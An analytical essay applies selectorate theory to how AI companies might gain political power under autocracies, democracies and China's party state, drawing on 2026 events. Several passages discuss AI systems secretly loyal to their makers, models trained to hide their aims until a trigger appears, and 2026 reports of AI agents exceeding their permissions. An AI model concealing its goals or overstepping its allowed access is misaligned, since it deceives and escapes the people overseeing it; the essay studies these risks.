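Someone who controls only part of the armed forces may still succeed, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop the rest from intervening. Forethought does not use selectorate theory, but the theory can classify the firm in each case:

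| Danger | Supplier | Member of the coalition | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to the ruler | She can run and update it without the firm | Only the firm can keep it working | Does not arise |
| AI secretly loyal to its makers | Only in appearance | The hidden systems can block a winner but cannot win alone | The hidden systems can win alone |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | The ruler has it and does not need the firm | The ruler has it only through the firm | The firm's leaders have it and she does not |

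Secret loyalty is the hardest of the three to fit into the theory, which assumes that a ruler knows how much her supporters like her. A ruler facing secret loyalty is wrong about her own coalition, so she may fall even if she pays the right people the right amounts.

Each danger depends on conditions that may not hold. Singular loyalty lets the ruler do without people only if the AI can fully replace them. Secret loyalty would be hard to hide at present, because building it into a leading model takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to detect. The risk of secret loyalty grows if AI takes over the research, because fewer people would be there to notice and outside auditors might have weaker tools than the company. That risk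 therefore depends partly on whether auditing improves before the company replaces its own researchers.

Exclusive access requires a long lead over competitors. Davidson and his colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to fall as training costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development and as governments centralise the work. Public rankings do not show such a lead so far, but companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so the rankings may miss a lead in unreleased models.

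Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers, and that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several, so that nobody can command enough military AI to stage a coup. In selectorate terms, these rules put people back into the winning coalition. If a system will not act without the consent of five officials, the ruler needs all five. Forethought recognises that the ruler has a strong reason to remove such rules, but answers that a government cannot change the terms of a company's contract on its own, and that officials who would lose influence can oppose the change.

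### Who would resist?

If nobody knows which 20 of the 60 supporters in the example the ruler will keep, all 60 have good reason to resist. Each already has $20, while a one-in-three chance of up to $50 is worth at most $16.67 on average.

The ruler could choose the 20 in advance and promise that they will gain, but they should doubt that promise. Once the other 40 have gone, the 20 will fear losing their own places, so the ruler can keep them cheaply. If the challenger can hire AI too, the ruler has to pay them only $5.09 each, about a quarter of what they had before. With these numbers, the people she keeps would gain only if the coalition fell to five or fewer.

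The ruler can replace the first ten supporters without giving anybody a material reason to complain. These supporters receive only the public good, which outsiders enjoy too, so they lose nothing when she drops them. By the time the public good disappears, they are no longer in the coalition and their support does not matter. This result is weaker in the full theory, where rulers always give supporters some private goods, so even the first people dropped would lose something.

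Supporters face a different choice when the coalition is already small. If AI cuts it from 20 members to ten, pay for those who remain rises from $5.09 to $10.09. A supporter who feels safe will welcome the cut, while one who is sure to lose his place will oppose it. One with an even chance of staying expects about $5.05, almost what he gets now, so he has little reason to object to this cut or the next. He would object more if losing his place meant prison or exile.

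The ruler's own bill barely falls in this case, from about $102 to $101. A ruler who already has a small coalition would replace people mainly because she feared them.

*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) describes the same trade-off in the full theory. Supporters in medium-sized coalitions do worst. They can gain from a purge that spares them or from a larger coalition, so they may back either the ruler or the reformers.

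### Fear of coups and fear of revolt

The same study tests when rulers shrink or widen their coalitions. It predicts that a ruler who fears a coup by insiders will purge them, and that one who fears a popular revolt will widen her coalition. It also predicts that fear of a coup or revolt matters more than the event itself, because a ruler who sees a threat coming tries to prevent it.

In the first of the test's two steps, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used about 7,400 observations, each covering one country in one year, to estimate the risk of a coup, a revolution and a change of leader. Their predictors included coalition size, protests, economic conditions, how long the leader had ruled, and whether the leader would die of a chronic disease within five years. They measured coalition size with their V-Dem score, which runs from 0 to 1.

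In the second step, they used the estimated risks to predict how the score changed between the year before and two years after. They modelled both the direction of the change and its volatility, or unpredictability.

The results match the directions the theory predicts. A ten-percentage-point rise in the estimated risk of a coup was associated with a fall of about 0.037 in the coalition score, and the same rise in the risk of revolution with an increase of about 0.014. Actual revolutions had no average effect. Actual coups were associated with a fall of about 0.05 in the simpler model, but this disappeared in a more flexible model that let the effect vary with coalition size. Fear of a coup shrank mostly medium-sized coalitions, while fear of revolution widened small and medium-sized ones.

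Institutions changed a lot when a leader faced a high risk and survived. Among leaders who fell, the estimated risk made little difference to how much institutions changed. One proposed explanation is that leaders who failed to respond lost power, though a ruler in a hopeless position might also have had nothing useful to change.

The first step predicts poorly, since its variables explain 3 to 6 percent of the variation once the analysis allows for fixed differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say their theory implies this, because rulers prevent most foreseeable coups and revolts. A bad model would also predict poorly, so the weak fit does not help decide whether they are right. The second step is better evidence, because the two estimated risks push the score in opposite directions, as the theory predicts.

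The score combines the independence of election officials and opposition parties, barriers to forming parties, and whether a family, the army or a single party controls the succession. Like the older score, it might not change if a ruler replaced her generals with software.

Still, the study suggests which rulers would want AI most. Rulers who fear their officers have the strongest reason to replace them. Those who fear a revolt have usually had to offer the public more, but surveillance or automated police would give them another option. In Algeria and Sudan in 2019, insiders removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of protest. Protesters are much more likely to succeed when armed insiders are willing to stand aside, and automated forces under the ruler's sole control might never do so.

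This protection is limited when the ruler is terminally ill. The study's estimates imply that a terminal disease raises the risk of a coup by about six percentage points for a leader in the middle of the coalition scale, because supporters begin to look for their next patron. AI systems would not look for a new patron, but the company that maintains them would, and it could sell its help to a likely successor while the ruler was still alive.

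### The people behind the AI

Automated officers still need engineers to update them, staff to run the data centres, and suppliers of chips and electricity. If the ruler cannot do without these people, they replace the human officers in her coalition. A dozen engineers might then have more influence than hundreds of colonels had, because fewer people would have to agree before they could stop the system.

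The groups differ in how quickly they could hurt the ruler. Engineers with control of a live system could stop it in an afternoon. Chip makers are just as hard to replace. Carvalho reported in January 2025 that TSMC made 92 percent of the most advanced processors in Taiwan, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print them. But if these companies refused to sell, the ruler's existing chips would keep working for years. They are also foreign to nearly every ruler, so selectorate theory places them outside the coalition however much she depends on them.

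Engineers and other technical staff would have to act together, since a company can usually replace one person. AI company staff have organised in public, as with the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing a letter is much less risky than refusing to maintain a government's weapons. The first employees to refuse may also find themselves alone, the same problem that stops officers from joining a coup.

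The influence of the firm's engineers may not last. Forethought describes AI companies in which automated research leaves only a few executives with access to the best systems. If AI replaced the engineers before it replaced the officers, the engineers would lose their influence before the ruler came to depend on them. If it replaced the officers first, there would be a period when the engineers could stop her.

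### Would AI obey better than an officer?

The ruler also has to trust the AI itself. In 2026, leading developers reported cases in which their AI agents exceeded their permissions. Such an agent can endanger a ruler even if it isn't serving a rival. For example, an AI guard can bring her down by locking the wrong minister in his office or starting a fight she wanted to avoid.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose a ruler needs at least 30 of her 40 officers to obey an order, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, more than ten refuse about once in every 700 orders. If she replaces them with 40 copies of one AI model that disobeys 1 percent of the time, and all the copies disobey at once, her orders fail once in every 100, even though each copy disobeys less often than an officer.

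Real officers talk to one another and wait to see which side is winning, which is how coups succeed. The comparison assumes they decide independently, so it exaggerates how safe they are for the ruler, and it would favour the AI if officers mostly rebelled in groups. A ruler could reduce the risk of shared failure by using models from several firms, but this would give more firms access to her forces. She could also keep some officers to check the machines, but those officers would have to be able to stop the machines, so she would need their loyalty as well.

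## What does the theory predict for democracies?

An elected leader can replace some of her officials with software, but as long as elections are honest, she still needs the support of millions of voters. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that private favours to one company will do little to keep her in office. The theory's originators did not write about AI firms, so the calculations below are again inferences from their model.

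### What a favour costs an elected leader

The elected leader in the first section's example has $1,000 and needs 100 supporters out of 200 people. If she spends everything on the public good, each person gets a benefit worth $20. If she instead gives $100 to an AI firm in every round, the benefit falls to $18 per person, and a challenger who promises the full $20 can win over any of her 100 supporters.

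The leader can survive a challenger's better offer if her supporters like her even slightly. The model assumes that a new ruler soon behaves as the old one did, so a voter who defects gains $2 in the challenger's first round and nothing after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a liking for the leader worth 20 cents a round adds up to $2, enough to keep the voter. This may be why governments with large coalitions still hand out favours. But the leader has to satisfy the least devoted supporter she needs, and in a close election that person may not like her at all.

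A firm can be worth its $100 to her in three ways:

- It can improve what the government provides. If its AI made the remaining $900 go one-ninth further, everyone would get $20 again.
- It can make the leader more popular, by at least 20 cents a round with her least devoted supporter.
- It can reduce the number of supporters she needs. Private rewards beat the public good only when she needs fewer than 50 people, so she would have to do without at least 51 of the 100.

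In the first case the firm's fee is a price rather than a favour, and the public's gain depends on competition. A firm without rivals could charge the full $100 and leave voters no better off. If several firms offered the same AI and the fee fell close to zero, each voter would get about $22.

### How many votes are enough?

Democracies differ in how many voters a leader needs. The table applies the example to three systems. The second row is the two-party parliament described earlier. The last row applies the same reasoning to three equal parties, where about a third of the votes can win a district.

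| System | Share of voters that can be enough | Supporters needed out of 200 | Each one's share of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly elected president, two candidates | about half | 100 | $10 |
| Parliament with single-member districts, two parties | about a quarter | 50 | $20 |
| The same parliament, three equal parties | about a sixth | 33 | $30 |

The public good is worth $20 in every row, so the president should provide it, the first prime minister would do equally well by providing it or paying off supporters, and the second should pay off her supporters. Real governments are less extreme, because a budget divided among several million voters gives each very little, while defence or clean water may be worth a great deal to all of them. Still, the order of the three leaders suggests that a firm seeking favours should do best where several parties compete for a parliament elected from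 single-member districts. In Britain, which has such a system, Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the July 2024 general election with about 34 percent of the vote.

*The Logic of Political Survival* is inconsistent about proportional systems, in which parties win seats in line with their votes. The main text says winning coalitions in these systems can be well below a quarter of the selectorate, but a note says party-list systems should behave like directly elected presidencies. The coalition's size may depend on whose support counts, because the parties in a majority government together have roughly half the votes, while the prime minister's own party may have far fewer. A small party that supplies the last few seats a government needs for its majority can bring that government down, so a company that funded such a party could matter more than the party's share of the vote suggests.

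States choose the US president through electors, so a candidate can win with fewer popular votes than the opponent, as Donald Trump did in 2016. In Congress, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome opposition. A company therefore needs a broad majority to get a new law passed but only 41 senators to stop one.

### Supplying what voters judge the government on

Defence is the public good that an AI firm can most obviously help to supply. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came into dispute over how the department could use them. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous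 weapons, while the department wanted the right to "all lawful use".

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk on 3 March. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove every Anthropic product and barred contractors from using Claude in department work.

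The 180 days are a rough official estimate of how long it takes to replace a leading AI supplier. If a round lasts a year, a half-year delay adds almost nothing to what a firm can demand. A rival was also available, because Hegseth had announced in January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the military's networks, including classified ones. But replacement may have been incomplete. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials told the appeals court in October that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

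Anthropic kept its terms and lost the contract, then sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside one of the supply chain risk designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

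On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

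In the theory's terms, Anthropic was a supplier, since the president could lose its goodwill without losing office. The courts protected it in a way that a ruler with a small coalition would be less likely to tolerate. But coalition size cannot explain the whole dispute. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not take this form in Europe. Many European governments also answer to large electorates, so if she is right, procurement law matters too.

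Britain shows how a firm can keep its place when the government changes. In November 2023, under a Conservative government, England's health service awarded a group led by the American company Palantir a seven-year, £330 million contract to build a data platform for hospitals. Labour took office the following July and kept the contract. Palantir did not need to be in either party's coalition to keep this profitable contract, and neither party had to outbid the other for its support. It is less clear whether another company could have taken over, because hospitals would have had to move their data and retrain staff. Such a firm is likely to survive a change of ruler, as an indispensable coalition member would, but it cannot decide who wins.

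Governments can also seek credit for making AI safe. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic was one of them, four days after it lost its appeal. The administration's AI task force met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

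- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord offered no company a contract or a monopoly. Its private value to the firms, if any, was that a voluntary promise might delay binding rules. Six competitors signed together, so a single company that stayed out would have had little bargaining power. It is hard to say who gave way, because the firms accepted outside auditors and the government accepted promises it cannot enforce in court.

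A firm can win public credit for a leader only if the public wants what it supplies, and by late 2026 many Americans did not. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll from November in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, says the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. To these voters, AI looked more like a burden that the government had let companies impose on them.

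### Buying votes with money

Elon Musk has probably come closer than any other owner of an AI company to joining a president's coalition. He spent at least $288 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. He then led the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to cut federal spending.

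Musk left around 30 May 2025 and attacked the president's tax and spending bill. In the quarrel that followed, he claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him (IBTimes UK, *Trump Warns Elon Musk*, 2026). Trump wrote on 5 June that cancelling Musk's subsidies and contracts would be the easiest way to save billions.

Even if Musk was right about 2024, Trump no longer needed his money to win the presidency, because Trump was already in office and the constitution bars him from a third term. The selectorate model has no term limits, but it explains why past help gives a supporter no power over a ruler. His influence depends on whether she needs him to survive the next challenge, and in 2025 Trump could do without Musk at least until the 2026 midterm elections, which decide control of Congress.

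Trump and Musk made peace in stages from September 2025. *Trump-Musk, la pace si firma a rate* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper La Notizia that is openly hostile to both men, lists what followed. The Pentagon brought in Grok in January 2026. In April, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, became one of 12 companies sharing up to $3.2 billion for space-based missile interceptors, and in May it won two Space Force contracts worth a total of $6.45 billion. Világgazdaság, citing a New York Times count, reports that Musk gave $474 million to political groups and candidates between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

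La Notizia points out that the two May contracts are worth more than fourteen times what Musk spent on the elections, using a slightly lower count of his spending. The comparison exaggerates his gain because a contract's value isn't profit. If SpaceX kept a tenth of the $6.45 billion, it would make $645 million, not much more than Musk spent. The order of events also doesn't prove that the donations won the contracts, which are for satellites, not AI.

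So Musk received private benefits, though the same contracts also provided defence, a public good. His companies had competitors for some of the work, but no other donor gave as much. Trump backed down from his threat to the contracts, and Musk from his plan to found a rival party.

The Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026 despite Musk's spending. About $212 million of it supported Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Musk then told an interviewer that he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending and was "not MAGA", as WFTV's *Musk backs away from MAGA after Republicans' midterm losses* reports, but Trump still called him a friend.

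Democrats plan to investigate technology firms' dealings with the administration, and one senator promised Musk a subpoena. Alex Karp, head of Palantir, said he had been a Democrat all his life and would be willing to support one for president in 2028. Under the pay formula, a supporter who expects to do badly under the next ruler should stay loyal to the present one. Karp and Musk seem to be trying to improve their chances under the next government instead. That makes sense where voters decide who governs, since a donor who stays loyal to a losing party gains nothing.

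### What the AI companies' election money achieved

The AI industry also tried to influence the midterms through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

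NDTV Profit gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Where the networks spent the money is more informative. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they put $50.7 million into primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

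Selectorate theory suggests one reason is that far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election, so a candidate needs fewer supporters and the same sum has more effect. Sledge's explanation is that the companies learned how unpopular AI had become and avoided attention. Both could be true, but Sledge's fits the timing better, because the networks cut back as public anger about data centres and jobs grew.

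The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but Leading the Future lost funding. OpenAI employees had no vote in the primary, but their objections led Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million donation to the group. The investor Ron Conway later said he would give it nothing more.

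In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a linked group spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Some winners also disappointed their backers, including Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida with over $2 million of the network's support and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Once a candidate has won, the donor cannot enforce the bargain until the next election, when the candidate has to face the voters again.

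These results don't measure how much the money helped, because Republicans lost seats across the country in 2026 and Graham might have lost by more without it. Musk made the same argument about his own spending. It is safer to conclude that large sums could not overcome a national swing, and that rival AI donors sometimes spent against each other. The light regulation the companies openly sought also helps the whole industry rather than one firm. Other donors could replace any one company, and the industry was the side that gave way, retreating from the contested races.

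### Can AI win the votes itself?

Money buys advertising, which many people ignore. A conversation with an AI system might influence voters more. But an experiment in which AI argued better than skilled human campaigners, or raised more in donations, would not show that it could change the result of an election.

A donation can follow directly from a conversation, while a vote may come weeks later, after a person has heard from the other side, friends and the news. Many voters also choose a party long before the campaign starts.

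Even a small effect could decide a close race if enough people talked to the system. Suppose it reaches one voter in ten and persuades one in twenty of those to switch sides. That moves 0.5 percent of voters but changes the margin by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Reaching one voter in ten may be the harder part, since most people do not choose to discuss politics with a candidate's software, though they might ask a general chatbot which party to support.

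Who can use an AI system matters as much as how persuasive it is. If both parties can hire equally good AI, their efforts largely cancel out, as the two networks' money did in New York, and the firms are only suppliers. A firm that offered the better system to only one side would have substantial influence over who governs. It would resemble the patrons who deliver blocs of votes in parts of India, though it could not be sure how many votes it had delivered.

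### Don't donors outweigh voters?

The model gives every member of the selectorate the same weight, but a person who gives $200 million matters more to a politician than one who only votes. One objection is therefore that the theory's account of democracy is naive. A leader may formally need half the voters but depend on a few dozen donors, in which case we would expect her to govern like a ruler with a small coalition.

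The theory already allows for blocs, and it can partly account for a donor by treating it as a kind of bloc. If it costs $200 of advertising to win one extra vote, then $212 million is worth about a million votes, and the donor counts for as much as a million ordinary supporters. The price of a vote is uncertain and presumably rises as the same people see the same advertisements again. Models with members of unequal power, such as that of Acemoglu and colleagues, drop the assumption of equality. The donor's weight depends on how much the other side spends and how many voters have already made up their minds, and in Texas it was too small to win.

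The objection is stronger for decisions that voters do not follow. In the model, everyone sees what the ruler offers, but few real voters would notice that a procurement rule favoured one company. A favour that costs each of them $2 may lose the ruler no support, and a donor would then get what he wanted without swinging an election. AI policy might have worked like this a few years earlier, but by November 2026 it was a campaign issue, and candidates had reason to fear voters more than super PACs.

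Donors also have an advantage when their goal is to block legislation. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His network's 41 winners were spread across both houses, so it had far too few senators to block a bill alone, but a handful may be enough when other senators object for different reasons. An election loss is therefore weak evidence about the industry's power to stop a bill.

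### Governing without officials' consent

A firm could also help an elected leader by running government agencies with its software, so that the leader depends less on officials' agreement. In a democracy, this does not directly reduce the winning coalition, because the leader still needs the same number of voters to win office.

Some officials protect the voters' power by counting ballots, carrying out court orders, publishing honest statistics and refusing illegal instructions. If AI did this work on the leader's orders, she might survive an election that she should have lost. The constitution would still require her to win half the voters, but in practice she would need fewer, so the winning coalition (W) would be smaller.

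In the example, the president could switch to private rewards only if she could ignore 51 of her 100 supporters, but a prime minister who needs only 50 could switch as soon as she could ignore one. Real changes would be more gradual, but in a system that starts with a smaller coalition, a smaller reduction would be enough to cause the shift.

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote about AI-enabled coups, described a version of this in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections. Small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Few people have jobs, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. A small group decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

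The scenario is odd for selectorate theory because voters do well materially. A large coalition still gets public benefits, as the theory predicts, but the companies gain control over questions that voters no longer decide. The theory focuses on what supporters receive and explains little about who sets the agenda.

Hadshar's argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all human work. She says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level, and she accepts that better tools could also help the majority to organise. The 2026 midterms fit her view that ordinary checks work for now. Voters took both houses of Congress from the president's party despite hundreds of millions of dollars from Musk and others, and the new majority will be able to issue subpoenas.

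The dispute over Claude raises the harder question of whose consent should replace the officials'. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance worked somewhat like an official's refusal to carry out an order. The 17 former officials warned the appeals court that companies would stop building in such limits if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. The court's majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to keep it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised.

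Hadshar sees the same difficulty in proposals to audit AI for secret loyalties. An audit could stop a company from seizing power through the systems it sells, but it could also remove hidden controls that a well-meaning company might have used to switch the systems off if the government tried to abuse them.

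## What does the theory predict for single-party regimes?

A ruling party with 100 million members can replace almost any official. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the party's leader can make her supporters rich and still spend little to keep their support. The leader should be able to do the same with an AI firm that serves the party, as long as other firms could do its work. The calculations below are inferences from the theory's model.

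### Rich but replaceable

Suppose a leader has 300 billion yuan a year to spend on favours and needs 300 supporters out of 100 million party members. By the pay formula with δ = 0.9, she can keep each one's support for about 100 million yuan a year, a tenth of what a challenger could offer. Her supporters are very rich, but she keeps about 270 billion yuan.

An AI firm's owner might get a similar bargain, with large contracts, protection from competitors and no power to ask for more. But a large party doesn't make a firm replaceable. China has 100 million party members who might become officials, and only a handful of companies that can train a leading AI model. The firm's bargaining power depends on how many rivals the next leader could choose from. If she will need one of n equally good firms and is equally likely to pick any of them, the firm's inclusion probability is 1/n. The pay formula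 then gives these results for δ = 0.9:

| Equally good firms | Required pay for the one the leader uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the challenger's offer |
| 2 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

One rival removes most of the firm's bargaining power, and further rivals reduce it only a little more. A firm with no rivals costs a single-party leader ten times as much as an ordinary supporter. In the earlier example of a monarchy or junta, it costs about five and a half times as much, because ordinary supporters are more expensive there. A single-party leader therefore pays the least for a firm that has rivals, but her costs rise the most if those rivals disappear.

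As noted earlier, the owner gains from a lack of rivals only if the party cannot dismiss him and keep the systems running.

### New money and new allies

Kaire (2025), in *The Road to Repression*, asks why so many dictatorships stayed repressive after they embraced free markets. Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek had expected people to oppose the government more easily once they no longer depended on it for jobs and credit. Kaire's explanation is that the officials and officers who already share power fear that new business owners will force their way into the regime and dilute their influence. If these insiders are strong enough to remove the leader, he has to reassure them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. A leader whose insiders are weak doesn't need to reassure them. After reforms threatened the party elite, Mexico's presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long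 tolerated.

In a July 2026 interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire extends the argument to AI. A new source of wealth can let a leader bring in allies who owe their success to him, and so weaken the old elite. His main example is China, where the state has promoted AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who were more independent. He thinks the promoted firms could become an alternative base of support for Xi, but says nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

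The pay formulas show why a leader would want such allies and why bringing them in is risky. Suppose a challenger offers $100 to each of a leader's ten supporters, all established insiders with an even chance of keeping their places under the next leader. Keeping them loyal costs the leader about $18 each, or $182 in all. Replacing five of them with entrepreneurs whom a new leader would almost certainly drop cuts the total to about $141.

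But the five remaining insiders have seen what happened to their colleagues. If they now think they have only a 70 percent chance of staying under the present leader, each will want about $36, and the total rises to $229. The leader saves money if she replaces everyone quickly or convinces those who remain that they are safe. Kaire's repressive leaders take the second approach by attacking outsiders to please insiders.

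The political scientist Victor Shih describes a related strategy in his book *Coalitions of the Weak*, discussed in The China Project's *Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled* (2023). In his last years Mao Zedong relied on people with compromised pasts or little experience, who could not easily have ruled without him. Like them, even a brilliant AI founder commands no troops and has no network of officials.

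In *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, Yao (2018) disagrees with selectorate theory about what the ruler wants. He argues that an autocrat prefers a larger coalition because it creates more wealth for him to take, while the existing members want to keep it small. In his account, a coalition is stable only if its member groups have similar political power. A leader might then welcome AI firms into the coalition, but a firm that grew much stronger than the army or the provincial party chiefs would destabilize the coalition.

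Kaire's idea requires the firms to depend on Xi in particular. Any Chinese leader would probably want a successful AI company to stay in business, so its founder would have little reason to defend Xi against a rival within the party. The founders also lack a formal say, since the Central Committee that took office in 2022 includes no founder of a leading private AI company. A study of how Chinese AI firms' share prices react to news about Xi's health, like Fisman's study of Suharto's Indonesia, would directly test whether the firms depend on him.

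### How China's party controls the firms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest share listing. The authorities stopped it two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent.

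Ant's payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users and kept working throughout. The party removed the founder's control and kept the system, which is good evidence that a founder can be far more replaceable than his company. The regulators had ordinary reasons to act, because Ant arranged enormous sums in consumer loans while putting little of its own money at risk. Still, they had let the listing go ahead until Ma's speech.

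The state can also buy influence cheaply by taking a stake of about 1 percent, known as a special management share or golden share, which comes with a board seat or a say over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The party's constitution also calls for a party organisation in any company with three or more party members, and China's company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. These organisations give the party a presence inside private firms, but many seem to do little beyond recruiting members and holding study sessions, so their existence alone is weak evidence of control.

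AI firms also face their own controls. In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct policy from above the ministries, and Kaire notes that one of Xi's closest allies leads it. Rules from the same year require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When the AI company Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, its prospectus listed about six sets of AI rules it had to follow. Realtid's *Kina vill vinna AI-racet*, a Swedish article based on New York Times reporting, says that a company that breaks them could be banned from operating.

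The party has also made it harder for firms and their staff to leave. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The sources were anonymous, and neither company commented.

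Beijing also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. People abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but firms would face controls on licensing the technology or running it on foreign servers. Permission to release a model openly or license it overseas is a private good, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered their models for both.

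These exits matter to the theory even though its model leaves them out. In the model, a supporter who dislikes the ruler's offer can only back a challenger. A firm that can move to Singapore can refuse a low price even when no challenger exists. Its other options have also narrowed for reasons the party did not choose. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang reports that foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023, and attributes the fall to tension with the United States. In October 2026 the US government published an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government condemned the order. Each restriction leaves a Chinese firm more dependent on customers and investors at home.

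### Where the party needs the firms

The party goes to this trouble because it needs the companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, finds that innovation at private technology firms, supported by the state, drives most of China's AI growth. State planning has also caused problems, such as the inefficient allocation of AI chips.

The campaign against technology companies also cost them more than a trillion dollars in market value after late 2020. On 17 February 2025, with growth weaker and American chip controls tighter, Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them they had broad prospects. Ma attended, as did Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May, with promises of fair competition and protection of property. Officials often credit private companies with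 over 60 percent of China's output and over 80 percent of its urban jobs.

The party needs private business as a whole, which is different from needing any one company. Xi decided who came to the meeting, and the new law reaffirms the party's leadership. A leader can rely heavily on an industry even if each company in it is easy to replace, just as an army relies on soldiers it can replace individually.

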